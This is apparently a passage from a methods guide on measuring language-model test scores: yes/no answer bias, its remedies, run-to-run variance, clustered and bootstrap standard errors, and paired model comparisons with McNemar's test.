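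The preferred answer also depends on the questions and the prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova (*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Cognitive Science Society, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two balanced sets of questions. One set asks about properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other gives a short context, such as that Chao is making Yan's job easier, then asks whether Chao is helping Yan. With only the question in the prompt, all four families leaned towards yes on the first set, but three leaned towards no on the second. Adding two solved examples reversed the lean of one family on each set. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased on average than versions without that training.

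The preference can reverse even between releases of the same model. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a certain tool was wise in a given situation. Of two releases of Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, one leaned toward yes and the other toward no.

The preference for "no" appears to be strongest when a model doesn't know the answer. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) sorted questions by whether each of four older models knew the answer, had it wrong or lacked the knowledge, then compared yes/no questions with a choice between two written-out statements. When a model lacked the knowledge, the yes/no format increased the preference for the negative answer in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The models seem to have used "no" as a default guess. Letting them reply "unanswerable" generally reduced the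 preference, but Qwen2.5 7B also lost about 60% of its correct "no" answers on questions it had known.

### Word, position and verdict

When a model told to "Answer yes or no" answers "yes", it gives a verdict on the question, uses a particular word, and picks the option listed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these three factors using 1.35 million clean-slate prompts. It tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, most of which differ in the amount of reasoning. Its 20 moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy.

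Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the course when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. The difference

$$b = p_+ - p_-$$

is zero for a consistent model, positive for one drawn to "yes" and negative for one drawn to "no". Repeating the questions with "no" printed first splits b into a part that follows the word and a part that follows the position.

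A preference for the word "yes" still can't be distinguished from a preference for affirming the question, because "yes" always affirms it. Huang therefore replaced the words with the letters A and B, and varied which letter affirmed the question and which option came first. Huang calls any remaining preference for affirming the question "verdict attachment".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest yes/no difference, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. It said "no" most of the time, both when asked if it approved and when asked if it opposed. The word accounted for −0.70 of this difference and the position for −0.21, while verdict attachment was close to zero. Huang notes that some of this model's data were incomplete. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a yes/no difference of only −0.08, but its verdict attachment was +0.42. When answering with letters, it often chose whichever option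 affirmed the question.

Huang treats Luna's result as a hidden flaw that an ordinary check would miss. It may matter little to a tester who uses only yes/no questions, because whatever biases affect Luna's answers roughly cancel out in that format. But replacing "yes" and "no" with letters to remove a bias could introduce one.

Reasoning reduced some of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's difference 0.70 closer to zero. With Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word. But in the older models that Song, Yu and Yoon tested, chain of thought tended to strengthen the preference for "no". Testers therefore need to measure the bias again when they change the reasoning setting.

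Across Huang's dilemmas, the difference was large when a model was nearly undecided and disappeared when it clearly favored one side. A model could therefore look unbiased on an easy test but lean strongly toward yes or no on a harder one.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to balance the answer key. If half the correct answers are yes and half are no, a model that always answers yes scores 50%, the same as guessing. For an existing test, a tester can instead average the accuracy on yes-questions with the accuracy on no-questions, although if there are few no-questions, each one then has a large effect on the score.

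Balancing yes-questions and no-questions stops answer bias from raising a score, but the bias can still lower it. Take an illustrative model with a sensitivity of 2. With a neutral criterion, it gets 84% of both kinds of question right. With a strong lean towards yes, it gets 98% of the yes-questions and 50% of the no-questions right, so its balanced score falls to 74% even though it tells the questions apart equally well. Users who need an answer get less accurate ones, but the lower score understates what the model can work out. Reporting both accuracies alongside the total lets readers distinguish bias from a weaker ability to tell the questions apart.

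Another remedy is to give each question a negated twin with the opposite answer. This balances the key within every topic, so a model can't gain by associating a topic with "yes". Testers can also credit a pair only if both answers are right, which gives a constant answerer 0% and a coin toss 25%. (Twins count as one group in the error calculation.)

Negation can also make a question harder or change its meaning, as "Does it not follow ...?" did. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) words its negated questions in the form "This is not a courts question, correct?", which both reverses the answer and invites agreement. Parikh found that such endings also affect answers. Across 106 models asked about personal choices, adding "right?" to one kind of question lowered agreement by seven points on average, and "correct?" had a similar effect on each model.

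Kim and colleagues also require a model to answer every version of a question correctly, and found near-zero scores alongside good average accuracy. These scores are harder to interpret than scores on pairs, because each of their legal, financial and medical cases has at least 54 yes/no versions. A model that got each version right with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would get all 54 right only about 6% of the time.

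Changing the facts in a question is often a better way to reverse its correct answer than adding "not". Bhatt and Ivanova replace an iguana with a trolley, and Dong and colleagues ask about a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. The questions in each pair have opposite answers, and neither pair uses a negation. However, the two questions in a pair may still differ in difficulty.

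Testers can check for other preferences by changing the answer labels or their order. For example, they can offer "(A) Yes (B) No" in half the prompts and reverse the options in the rest. In Parikh's study, using letters removed much of the older models' extra agreement after "right?", which suggests that part of it was a preference for the word "yes". Averaging over both orders cancels a preference for the first option or for the letter A, but it doesn't remove verdict attachment. The resulting score also applies to a lettered format that users may never see.

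Calibration corrects the model's token probabilities instead of the questions. The tester runs a balanced sample, calculates the average difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", and requires the model to exceed that difference before its answer counts as yes:

$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) > \bar{g}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average difference in the sample. In their 2025 paper, Bhatt and Ivanova brought the bias close to zero this way, with small average gains in accuracy. A cruder version, which measures the model's preference with no question in the prompt, often overshot and produced a bias in the opposite direction.

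The gains from correction depend on how biased the model was. A later study, *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), raised the accuracy of the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training from 59% to 88% on simple reading questions. The instruction-trained version had almost no bias on the questions about properties, and its accuracy on them stayed at 86%. About 100 calibration questions were enough, but the correction rarely transferred well. It kept at least 80% of its benefits in 22% of transfers to another dataset and in only 10% of transfers to another model or prompt.

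Calibration also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It doesn't suit models that reason before answering, because their probabilities for yes and no are usually close to 0 or 1 by the end of the reasoning. The calibrated score shows what the model could achieve with a better threshold, but users get the uncorrected answers unless they apply the same correction.

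If none of this is possible, a tester can drop the yes/no format. Huang had models state their decision in their own words and used two other models to classify the replies. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned opposite decisions. This method prevents the printed answer words and their order from influencing the decision, but it can't show how the same model would behave when it has to answer in one word.

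## What averaging over runs corrects

Averaging over runs reduces only the error caused by a model answering the same question differently on different tries. It doesn't correct for scoring errors, ambiguous questions or answer bias, because these affect every run in the same way. A score also depends on which questions the test contains, and on a short test this often matters more than the variation between runs.

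### The variance formula

Suppose a model answers each of n questions K times, always in clean-slate prompts, and the tester averages all the scores. In Miller's framework, the n questions are independent random draws from a larger set of similar questions, and the tester wants to know the model's accuracy on that larger set. The average can differ from this accuracy because of which questions were drawn and which answers the model happened to give.

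Consider one question with a per-question probability p. A right answer scores 1, which is 1 − p above the expected mark, and a wrong answer scores 0, which is p below it. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value, so the variance of one answer is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is zero if the model always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model tosses a coin. Averaging K independent answers divides it by K. The questions also differ in p, which adds the variance of p across the larger set, Var(p). Averaging over n independent questions then divides the whole sum by n:

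$$\text{Var}(\text{mean score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nK}$$

E is the average over questions, Var(p) is the question variance, and E[p(1 − p)] is the answer variance. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Increasing the number of runs, K, shrinks only the part that comes from the answer variance. Even with unlimited runs, Var(p)/n remains, and only more questions can reduce it. The formula requires independent answers, so it doesn't hold if a provider resends stored replies.

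With a single run, the question variance and the answer variance add up to a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy. The standard error of one run therefore depends only on the accuracy and the number of questions. Further runs can reduce the standard error more when the answer variance is a larger share of the total.

### An invented test of 40 questions

Suppose a model always gets 24 questions right on a 40-question test, always gets 8 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 8 right. Its expected accuracy is (24 + 4)/40, or 70%. The average of p² is (24 + 2)/40 = 0.65, so the question variance is 0.65 − 0.70² = 0.16. Only the 8 questions with uncertain answers contribute to the answer variance, which is 8 × 0.25/40 = 0.05.

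If the tester runs the same 40 questions repeatedly, the score has a standard deviation of √(0.05/40), or 3.5 percentage points. The table compares this run-to-run spread with other figures a tester might calculate, all in percentage points. The third column assumes that the larger set has the same mix of steady and unsteady questions as the test.

| Runs | Standard error for these 40 questions | Standard error for similar questions | Result if every answer counts as independent |
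|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |

The run-to-run spread of 3.5 points measures how far the next run might differ from the expected score on this test. Averaging ten runs estimates the model's accuracy on exactly these 40 questions with a standard error of 1.1 points, which Keller and colleagues call the uncertainty of the benchmark accuracy.

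For generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on similar questions, the standard error after ten runs is 6.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 57% to 83%. This is only about a tenth narrower than the interval from a single run, despite ten times as many answers.

The 2.3 in the last column is wrong for both purposes. It would be right if the tester had asked 400 different questions once each, but the 400 answers come from 40 questions asked ten times each. Ten answers to a question that the model always gets wrong give hardly more information about the larger set than one does. In the unlimited row, the same mistake implies that a sample of 40 questions is enough to measure the model's accuracy on all similar questions exactly.

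Testers also often overstate the uncertainty in a score. NIST points out that the usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across questions, is too large if the tester cares only about the questions in the test.

### How much repetition can gain

Suppose another invented model always answers 24 of 40 questions correctly. If it chooses yes or no with equal probability on the other 16, its expected accuracy is 80%, its question variance is 0.06 and its answer variance is 0.10. The standard error in estimating its accuracy on similar questions is 6.3 percentage points from one run and 4.2 from the average of ten runs.

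If the same model says "no" whenever it doesn't know, and "no" is correct for half of the 16, its accuracy is again 80%, with a standard error of 6.3 points for one run. But its answers never change, so averaging ten runs leaves the standard error at 6.3 points. Repetition therefore helps much more with a model that guesses at random than with one that has a strong answer bias.

Miller gives an example in which repetition helps a lot. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. Compared with one run, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four runs by half, and unlimited runs by two thirds.

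Real tests can have far fewer questions in the middle of that range. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, mostly at temperature 0.3. On average, a model passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs. To show how much repetition could achieve, they calculated the ratio between the variance with one run and the variance with unlimited runs:

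$$\frac{\text{Var}(K=1)}{\text{Var}(K=\infty)} = 1 + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\text{Var}(p)}$$

Its median was 1.34, close to the 1.31 of the invented 40-question test. Unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how counting every answer as independent affects the interval. With five runs, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the same 99 problems. Their ratios may not carry over to yes/no questions, because a model can't pass a programming problem by guessing at random. They expect higher ratios at higher temperatures and on tests with more questions of medium difficulty.

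A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more runs and more questions. If a new question costs $c_q$ to write and check, and one answer costs $c_a$, Zhou and colleagues show that the error for similar questions is smallest with

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\text{Var}(p)}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_a}}$$

On the invented 40-question test, five or six runs would be best if a question cost 100 times as much as an answer. If the tester already has thousands of questions with known answers, $c_q$ is close to zero, and it is better to collect one answer to each of as many questions as possible. On the 40-question test, adding 13 questions, each asked once, would reduce the error as much as unlimited runs of the original 40.

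### Measuring the answer variance

A single run can't show how much of the variance comes from the questions and how much from the answers, because a wrong answer looks the same whether p is 0 or 0.5. Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to repeat their test, and find that two or three runs are enough for a usable estimate.

With two runs, half the share of questions whose mark changes estimates the answer variance, because two independent answers to a question get different marks with probability 2p(1 − p). On the invented test, each of the eight coin-flip questions has an even chance of changing, so about four of the 40 marks will change. That is 10%, and half of it is 0.05. With more runs, the tester can average the share of changed marks over all pairs of runs.

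Many reports instead give the standard deviation of a few total scores. This estimates the same run-to-run spread but discards the results for individual questions. When Wang simulated five runs of 100 coin-flip questions, the variance estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions, or about 22 times the typical error. The question-by-question method has an unusually large advantage when every question is a coin flip, but it is also better on more ordinary tests. On the invented 40-question test with three runs, the typical error of the estimated variance is about 20% using individual questions and nearly 100% using the three totals.

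*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the standard deviation over three runs that differ only in their random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a percentage point. The largest variation was on a test with 100 questions, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points, about what a model would produce if it answered 38 of the questions by coin flip and gave the same answers to the rest in every run. These figures help in judging whether a rerun would give a similar score, but they don't include the effect of choosing other questions. At 70% accuracy, for example, a single run of 100 questions estimates accuracy on similar questions with a standard error of 4.6 points, even if every run gives the same score.

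Repeating one prompt also doesn't measure the variation between wordings of a question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four older models with seven equivalent wordings per question and five answers to each, at temperature 0.7. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's marks differed between two answers to the same wording 6.6% of the time, and between answers to two different wordings 17.2% of the time. Marks differed more often between wordings than within one wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. By the halving rule, Qwen's answer variance was about 0.033 within one wording and 0.086 when the wording changed too. Averaging over runs of a single wording would leave more than half of that variation, and a user who phrases the question differently would still encounter it.

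### A published interval that is too narrow

In their test of geometric figures, Raganato and colleagues report that GPT-4 got 72.30% right over three runs of 432 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.44 points. This matches the formula for 432 × 3 = 1,296 independent answers:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.723 \times 0.277}{1{,}296}} = 2.44\%$$

But the 1,296 answers come from 108 questions, each in four versions with three answers per version, so there are twelve answers to each question. The table shows how much wider the interval gets if there are fewer independent observations. Only the ±2.44 was published, and the other two figures are recalculated from the published accuracy.

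| What counts as one independent observation | Number | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer, as published | 1,296 | ±2.44 |
| Each prompt | 432 | about ±4.2 |
| Each underlying question, if its four versions rise and fall together | 108 | about ±8.4 |

The ±4.2 leaves out the small benefit of averaging three runs. GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of 0.74 points across runs, so accounting for the averaging would barely change the interval. For accuracy on these 432 prompts alone, that standard deviation implies an interval of roughly ±0.8, although an estimate from three totals is rough. The published interval is therefore too wide for these prompts and too narrow for similar questions, as Zhou and colleagues found with programming problems.

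The best interval for similar questions probably lies between ±4.2 and ±8.4. The first three versions of each question are almost identical, so a model that gets one right will often get the others right. The fourth reverses the correct answer, so a model with a strong answer bias will tend to get it wrong when it gets the others right. Raganato and colleagues mostly found no significant difference in how well the models did on different versions, but their test can't show how often the same model gets all versions of a question right or all of them wrong.

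A comparable case in Miller's paper gives some idea. The mathematics test MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages. When Miller allowed for the link between translations, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, a factor of 1.9. If the translations had always risen and fallen together, the factor would have been 3.2. With m versions per question and an average correlation of r between their marks, the variance increases by a factor of

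$$1 + (m-1)r$$

so MGSM's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28. The same correlation between Raganato and colleagues' four versions would give GPT-4 an interval of about ±5.7. This is only a rough guide, because MGSM asks for numbers rather than yes or no, and translations differ more than near-identical English sentences.

With either interval, GPT-4 scores well above the 51% that a program would get by always answering "no". The choice of interval matters more for models in the middle of the ranking, such as Llama 3 8B, which got 59.5% right. Its published interval of ±2.67 is entirely above 51%, but with 108 independent observations the interval would be about ±9.3 and just include 51%.

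### Grouping answers by question

A tester can avoid this error by first averaging each question's marks over all runs. The 40-question test then yields 40 numbers, such as 1.0, 0.0 or 0.6, instead of 400 marks. Their standard deviation divided by √40 is the standard error of their mean as an estimate of accuracy on similar questions. The random variation in the answers needs no separate correction, because it already makes the 40 averages vary slightly more than the true values of p.

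Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for any test with related questions, give nearly the same result without averaging first. Let $s_{ik}$ be the mark for question i in run k and $\bar{s}$ the overall average. The tester adds up each question's deviations from the average before squaring them:

$$SE = \frac{1}{nK}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_{ik}-\bar{s})\right)^2}$$

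On the invented test with ten runs, a question the model always answers correctly contributes (10 × 0.3)² = 9 to the total, and one it always answers incorrectly contributes (10 × 0.7)² = 49. A coin-flip question contributes 6.5 on average. The total is 24 × 9 + 8 × 49 + 8 × 6.5 = 660, so the standard error is √660/400 = 6.4%. If the tester squares all 400 deviations separately, the total is only 84 and the standard error is 2.3%. Summing each question's deviations before squaring gives a much larger total because deviations on the same question mostly have the same sign.

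The same formula works for larger groups. For Raganato and colleagues' test, each group would contain all twelve answers to an underlying question, and for a reading test, all questions about the same passage. On DROP, which has many questions per passage, Miller found that grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

Software can do this grouping if its settings are right. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, averages repeated answers to each question by default before it calculates a standard error. According to Inspect's *Scoring Metrics*, a tester can replace the average with another rule, such as taking the most common result, which measures the accuracy of a vote instead. If the tester turns the combining step off, metrics with default settings receive every answer separately, and an ordinary standard error is again wrongly based on 400 observations.

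### Resampling whole questions

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by creating many imitation tests from the original data. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories, describes a version suited to repeated runs. For the 40-question test, the computer draws 40 questions at random from the original 40, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws a question, it includes all ten answers to it. It then calculates the accuracy on this imitation test. After thousands of repetitions, the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies is the confidence interval.

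The imitation tests vary with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, as the formula predicts. If the computer drew 400 individual answers instead, the standard deviation would again be 2.3 points. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore includes a bootstrap that always keeps the answers to a question together.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method with a hierarchical bootstrap, which also redraws the answers within each selected question and gives more cautious intervals. On the invented test, the extra step partly counts the answer variance twice, because that variance already affects each question's observed average. This raises the standard error from 6.4 to 6.5 points with ten runs, and from 6.8 to 7.0 with two.

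Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average because the formula gives the same answer with less work. The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a simple formula, such as the floor from the previous section (the lower of the accuracies on yes-questions and no-questions).

Keller and colleagues use a third approach, a mixed model that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. In their comparison of 22 language models, the mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averages did. It needs more assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across questions, and a tester with a few dozen questions has little data to check them against.

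Neither grouping nor the bootstrap can correct for an author's hand-picking of questions, because every imitation test draws on the same questions.

### Reading p from the token probabilities

If a model answers without reasoning first, the tester can read p from its first token's probabilities and use it as the question's score. Each coin-flip question on the invented test then always scores 0.5. The answer variance disappears from the formula, so one pass through the 40 questions gives the same standard error as unlimited runs, 6.3 points.

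The tester has to decide which tokens count as "yes" and which as "no". Suppose a model receives the earlier question about green triangles, whose correct answer is "no", and its first token is "No" with probability 62%, "no" with 6%, "Yes" with 27%, "yes" with 2%, and something else with 3%. Adding the two spellings of "no" gives p = 0.68 if every other reply counts as wrong. If the tester leaves out the 3% of replies that are unusable, p is 0.68/0.97, or about 0.70.

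The share of "something else" can be much larger. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studied which numbers models choose and calculated the probability that a model replies with a valid bare number. When the numbers went up to 30, this probability ranged from 21% to almost 100% among the instruction-trained cases that the study kept, and it was below 0.01% in one case that the study dropped. In such a case, a tester who compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would be measuring replies that the model almost never gives.

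A first token can also be the start of a longer reply. "No" might continue as "No one can tell from this information". The number study handles this by multiplying the probability of each answer by the probability that the reply ends there. For yes/no questions, a tester who accepts only bare answers can do the same:

$$P(\text{bare "no"}) = P(\text{"no"}) \times P(\text{end of reply} \mid \text{"no"})$$

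If the scoring rule uses only the first word, the tester needs just enough of the reply to tell that the word is "no".

Some services also hide the probabilities or show only some of them. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT returned only the five most likely tokens at the time and that Gemini returned none. It adds that the first token may begin a preliminary comment rather than the answer. A short list is usually enough for yes/no questions if the model follows the format, since "yes" and "no" should then be near the top.

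Scoring only the more likely word measures accuracy at temperature 0, not the average accuracy of sampled answers. With p = 0.7, the more likely word is right, so the score is 1 instead of 0.7. *MORABLES* (2025), a multiple-choice test on the morals of fables, compared the accuracy of answers sampled at temperature 1 with that of the most likely answers on 100 questions. For both Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, the two agreed within their uncertainty. We would expect this if the models nearly always gave their most likely answer, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a difference of a few points.

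Testers can't use token probabilities with many current models. Microsoft's 2025 documentation listed them as unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models. Even if they were available for those models, the probability of the final word would reveal little about p.

A probability read directly from the model can shift slightly between calls because of rounding differences caused by server load, so a few repeated readings are a useful check. These readings vary far less than sampled answers, because a shift from 0.70 to 0.72 changes the question's score by 0.02, while a different sampled word changes it by 1.

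### Why a lower temperature is no substitute

At temperature 0, a model's answers should hardly change between runs, so the run-to-run spread falls to nearly zero. But this doesn't make the score a more accurate estimate of performance on similar questions. On the invented test, the model would answer each of the eight coin-flip questions the same way every time. If it got four of them right, the question variance would rise from 0.16 to 0.21, and the standard error would be 7.2 points with any number of runs. At the original temperature, averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to 6.4 points.

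The loss is larger when more questions are uncertain. In another version of Miller's true/false example from the first section, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 turns every p into 0 or 1, which leaves the expected accuracy at 50% but triples the question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. On 40 such questions, one run has a standard error of 7.9 points at either temperature. More runs or the token probabilities can reduce this to 4.6 points at temperature 1 but can't reduce it at temperature 0.

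Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, when measuring the error in the difference between two models' scores. At temperature 0.8, most of the error came from randomness in the answers, while at 0.2, most came from the choice of questions. The total error was about the same at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature mainly moved error into the part that repeated runs cannot reduce.

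## Comparing two models on a small test

Testers often care more about which of two models scores higher than about either model's exact score. The most useful step is a paired comparison, in which testers give both models the same questions in the same answer format and compare the results question by question. Using the same format matters because the format alone can change which model scores higher.

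### Removing shared difficulty

Suppose model A scores 70% on one set of 40 questions and model B scores 80% on a different set. B may be better, or it may have had an easier set. If both answer the same set, an unusually easy question tends to raise both scores, and most of its effect disappears when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Miller expresses the saving as

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{n}$$

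The covariance measures how far the two models' per-question probabilities rise and fall together. It is positive if they find the same questions hard.

Let A be the model from the invented 40-question test in the previous section, with an expected score of 70%. Let B be identical, except that it always correctly answers four of the eight questions that A always gets wrong, which raises its expected score to 80%. The difference in p is 1 on those four questions and 0 on the other 36, so its variance is 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. Each model has an answer variance of 0.05, and these add up to 0.10. With K runs per model, the variance of the paired difference is (0.09 + 0.10/K)/40.

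The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, of the 10-point difference. The first two columns of results apply to similar questions in general, and the last applies only to these 40.

| Runs per model | Unpaired | Paired | Paired, these 40 questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 8.2 | 4.7 | 0 |

Ten runs reduce the standard error of A's own score by 11% and that of the paired difference by 27%. Pairing removes much of the variation between questions but none of the randomness in the answers, because the two models' random draws are independent. That randomness is therefore a larger share of the paired difference's error, so repeated runs reduce its standard error more.

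Wang found the same pattern in more than 100,000 pairs of real models. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the error of a paired difference than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one run. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

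Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who know only the published totals. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. The rule holds on the invented test, where the two standard errors are 6.9 and 7.2 points.

On yes/no questions, answer bias can make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one, reversing the usual benefit of pairing. If one model always says yes and another always says no, exactly one of them is right on each question. With 40 questions drawn at random from a pool in which half the correct answers are yes, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 15.8 points, while the unpaired formula gives 11.2. The paired figure is correct, so the unpaired formula would make the comparison look more precise than it is.

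### When four questions decide

With ten runs, B's 10-point lead is 2.0 times its paired standard error. A difference is usually considered significant if this ratio is above 1.96, so B's lead is just significant, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 19.8 points. But the two models truly differ on only four questions.

An exact sign test uses only the questions on which the models differ and counts how many favour each model. If A and B were equally good on similar questions in general, each such question would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that all four would favour the same model is

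$$p\text{-value} = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the models were equally good, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. (It is unrelated to the per-question probability p.) If the models differ on five questions and the same model is right on all five, the p-value is 0.063. With six out of six it is 0.031, so this test can't find a significant difference unless the models differ on at least six questions.

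The two methods disagree because the first assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when 36 differences are near zero and four are near one. However, the exact test is very conservative when so few questions differ. If two equally good models with unchanging answers differed on 10% of questions on average, the exact test would wrongly report a difference on about 0.5% of 40-question tests, while the bell-curve method would do so on about 4% to 5%, close to the intended rate. Still, the bell-curve result for B depends on a single question, since if B had gained three questions instead of four, its lead would be only 1.7 times the standard error and neither method would find a significant difference.

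### Intervals on small tests

The bell-curve assumption rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that testers shouldn't rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions.

They tested this with simulated models whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four lengths: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of tests. The usual interval did so in only 92.5% of tests with 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy too rarely, as did intervals based on clustered standard errors when the questions came in groups. In paired comparisons on short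 tests, all the methods they tried except the Bayesian ones fell well short of 95%.

The usual 95% interval is least reliable for strong models, because they often score near the top of a test. On a 40-question test taken once, the interval contains the model's true accuracy about 93% of the time if that accuracy is 70%, but only about 87% of the time if it is 95%. When a model gets every question right, as GPT-5 did on the 40 questions about kissing, hugging and deceiving, the usual standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

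For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula available in standard software, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then updates this with the results. After s right answers to N questions, the plausible accuracies follow the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+N-s)$$

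For 40 right answers out of 40, the central 95% of this distribution runs from 91.4% to 99.9%, and the Wilson interval is almost the same.

To compare models A and B, the tester draws thousands of accuracies from each model's distribution and counts how often B's is higher. If A gets 28 of 40 questions right and B gets 32, the probability that B is better is about 84%. This method ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues also give a paired version, which draws 10,000 possible combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, then gives more weight to those that better fit the question-by-question results. It can produce narrower intervals because it accounts for models' tendency to get the same questions wrong.

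A Bayesian calculation also shows why a p-value of 0.125 doesn't mean that the models are equally good. Consider the share of questions favouring B among those on which the models differ. If every possible value of this share is equally plausible before the test, then after four out of four favour B, the probability that the share is above one half is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. This figure depends on assuming that a completely one-sided difference is as plausible as an even split, so a tester who expected two similar models would get a lower one.

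Bowyer and colleagues anticipate this objection. They use the uniform starting point so that the results alone determine the interval, and report that it generally did no worse than the usual method even when the simulated models were mostly strong or mostly weak. They accept that the usual method works when its assumptions hold, but say there is no fixed number of questions above which it becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on long tests.

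Wang, by contrast, treats the bell curve as adequate above about 100 questions. The two positions are fairly close at that length, since an interval that contains the true value 92.5% of the time is still useful for many purposes. The case for the alternatives is much stronger on 40 questions. But the Wilson interval and the Beta formula require a single right-or-wrong mark per question, so a tester can't enter ten runs of 40 questions as 400 separate results.

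### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, compares two sets of right-or-wrong marks on the same questions. With one run per model, its exact version is the sign test described above. The table shows a typical run of the invented test, in which the eight coin-flip questions split evenly among the four possible outcomes.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 26 | 2 |
| A wrong | 6 | 6 |

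The models' marks differ on eight of the 40 questions. B does better on six of these and A on two. The other 32 questions don't help to show which model is better. A fair coin tossed eight times would split at least as unevenly as six to two about 29% of the time, so the p-value is 0.29.

Many papers use an approximation instead. If b questions favour one model and c favour the other, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) calculates

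$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and compares the result with a standard distribution. For four questions to none, this gives a p-value of 0.13, close to the exact 0.125. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula without subtracting the 1, which would produce a p-value of 0.046 for the same result and make it look significant. The exact version avoids the problem and takes one line of code. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses it.

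Large gaps can come from a few questions in real tests too. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), GPT-4o mini beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by 14.3 points on one set of German questions, but the exact p-value was 0.39. These figures are consistent with a 28-question test in which GPT-4o mini got eight questions right that Gemini missed, and Gemini got four right that GPT-4o mini missed.

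*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) compares ways of having a second model work on a question after a first model has. On 198 difficult science questions, one arrangement scored 79.3% and another 74.7%. Their results differed on only 23 questions, with the first arrangement correct on 16 and the second on seven (p = 0.095). Pairing the results by question narrows the 95% interval around the gap from about ±8.3 points to ±4.7, but the interval still just includes zero.

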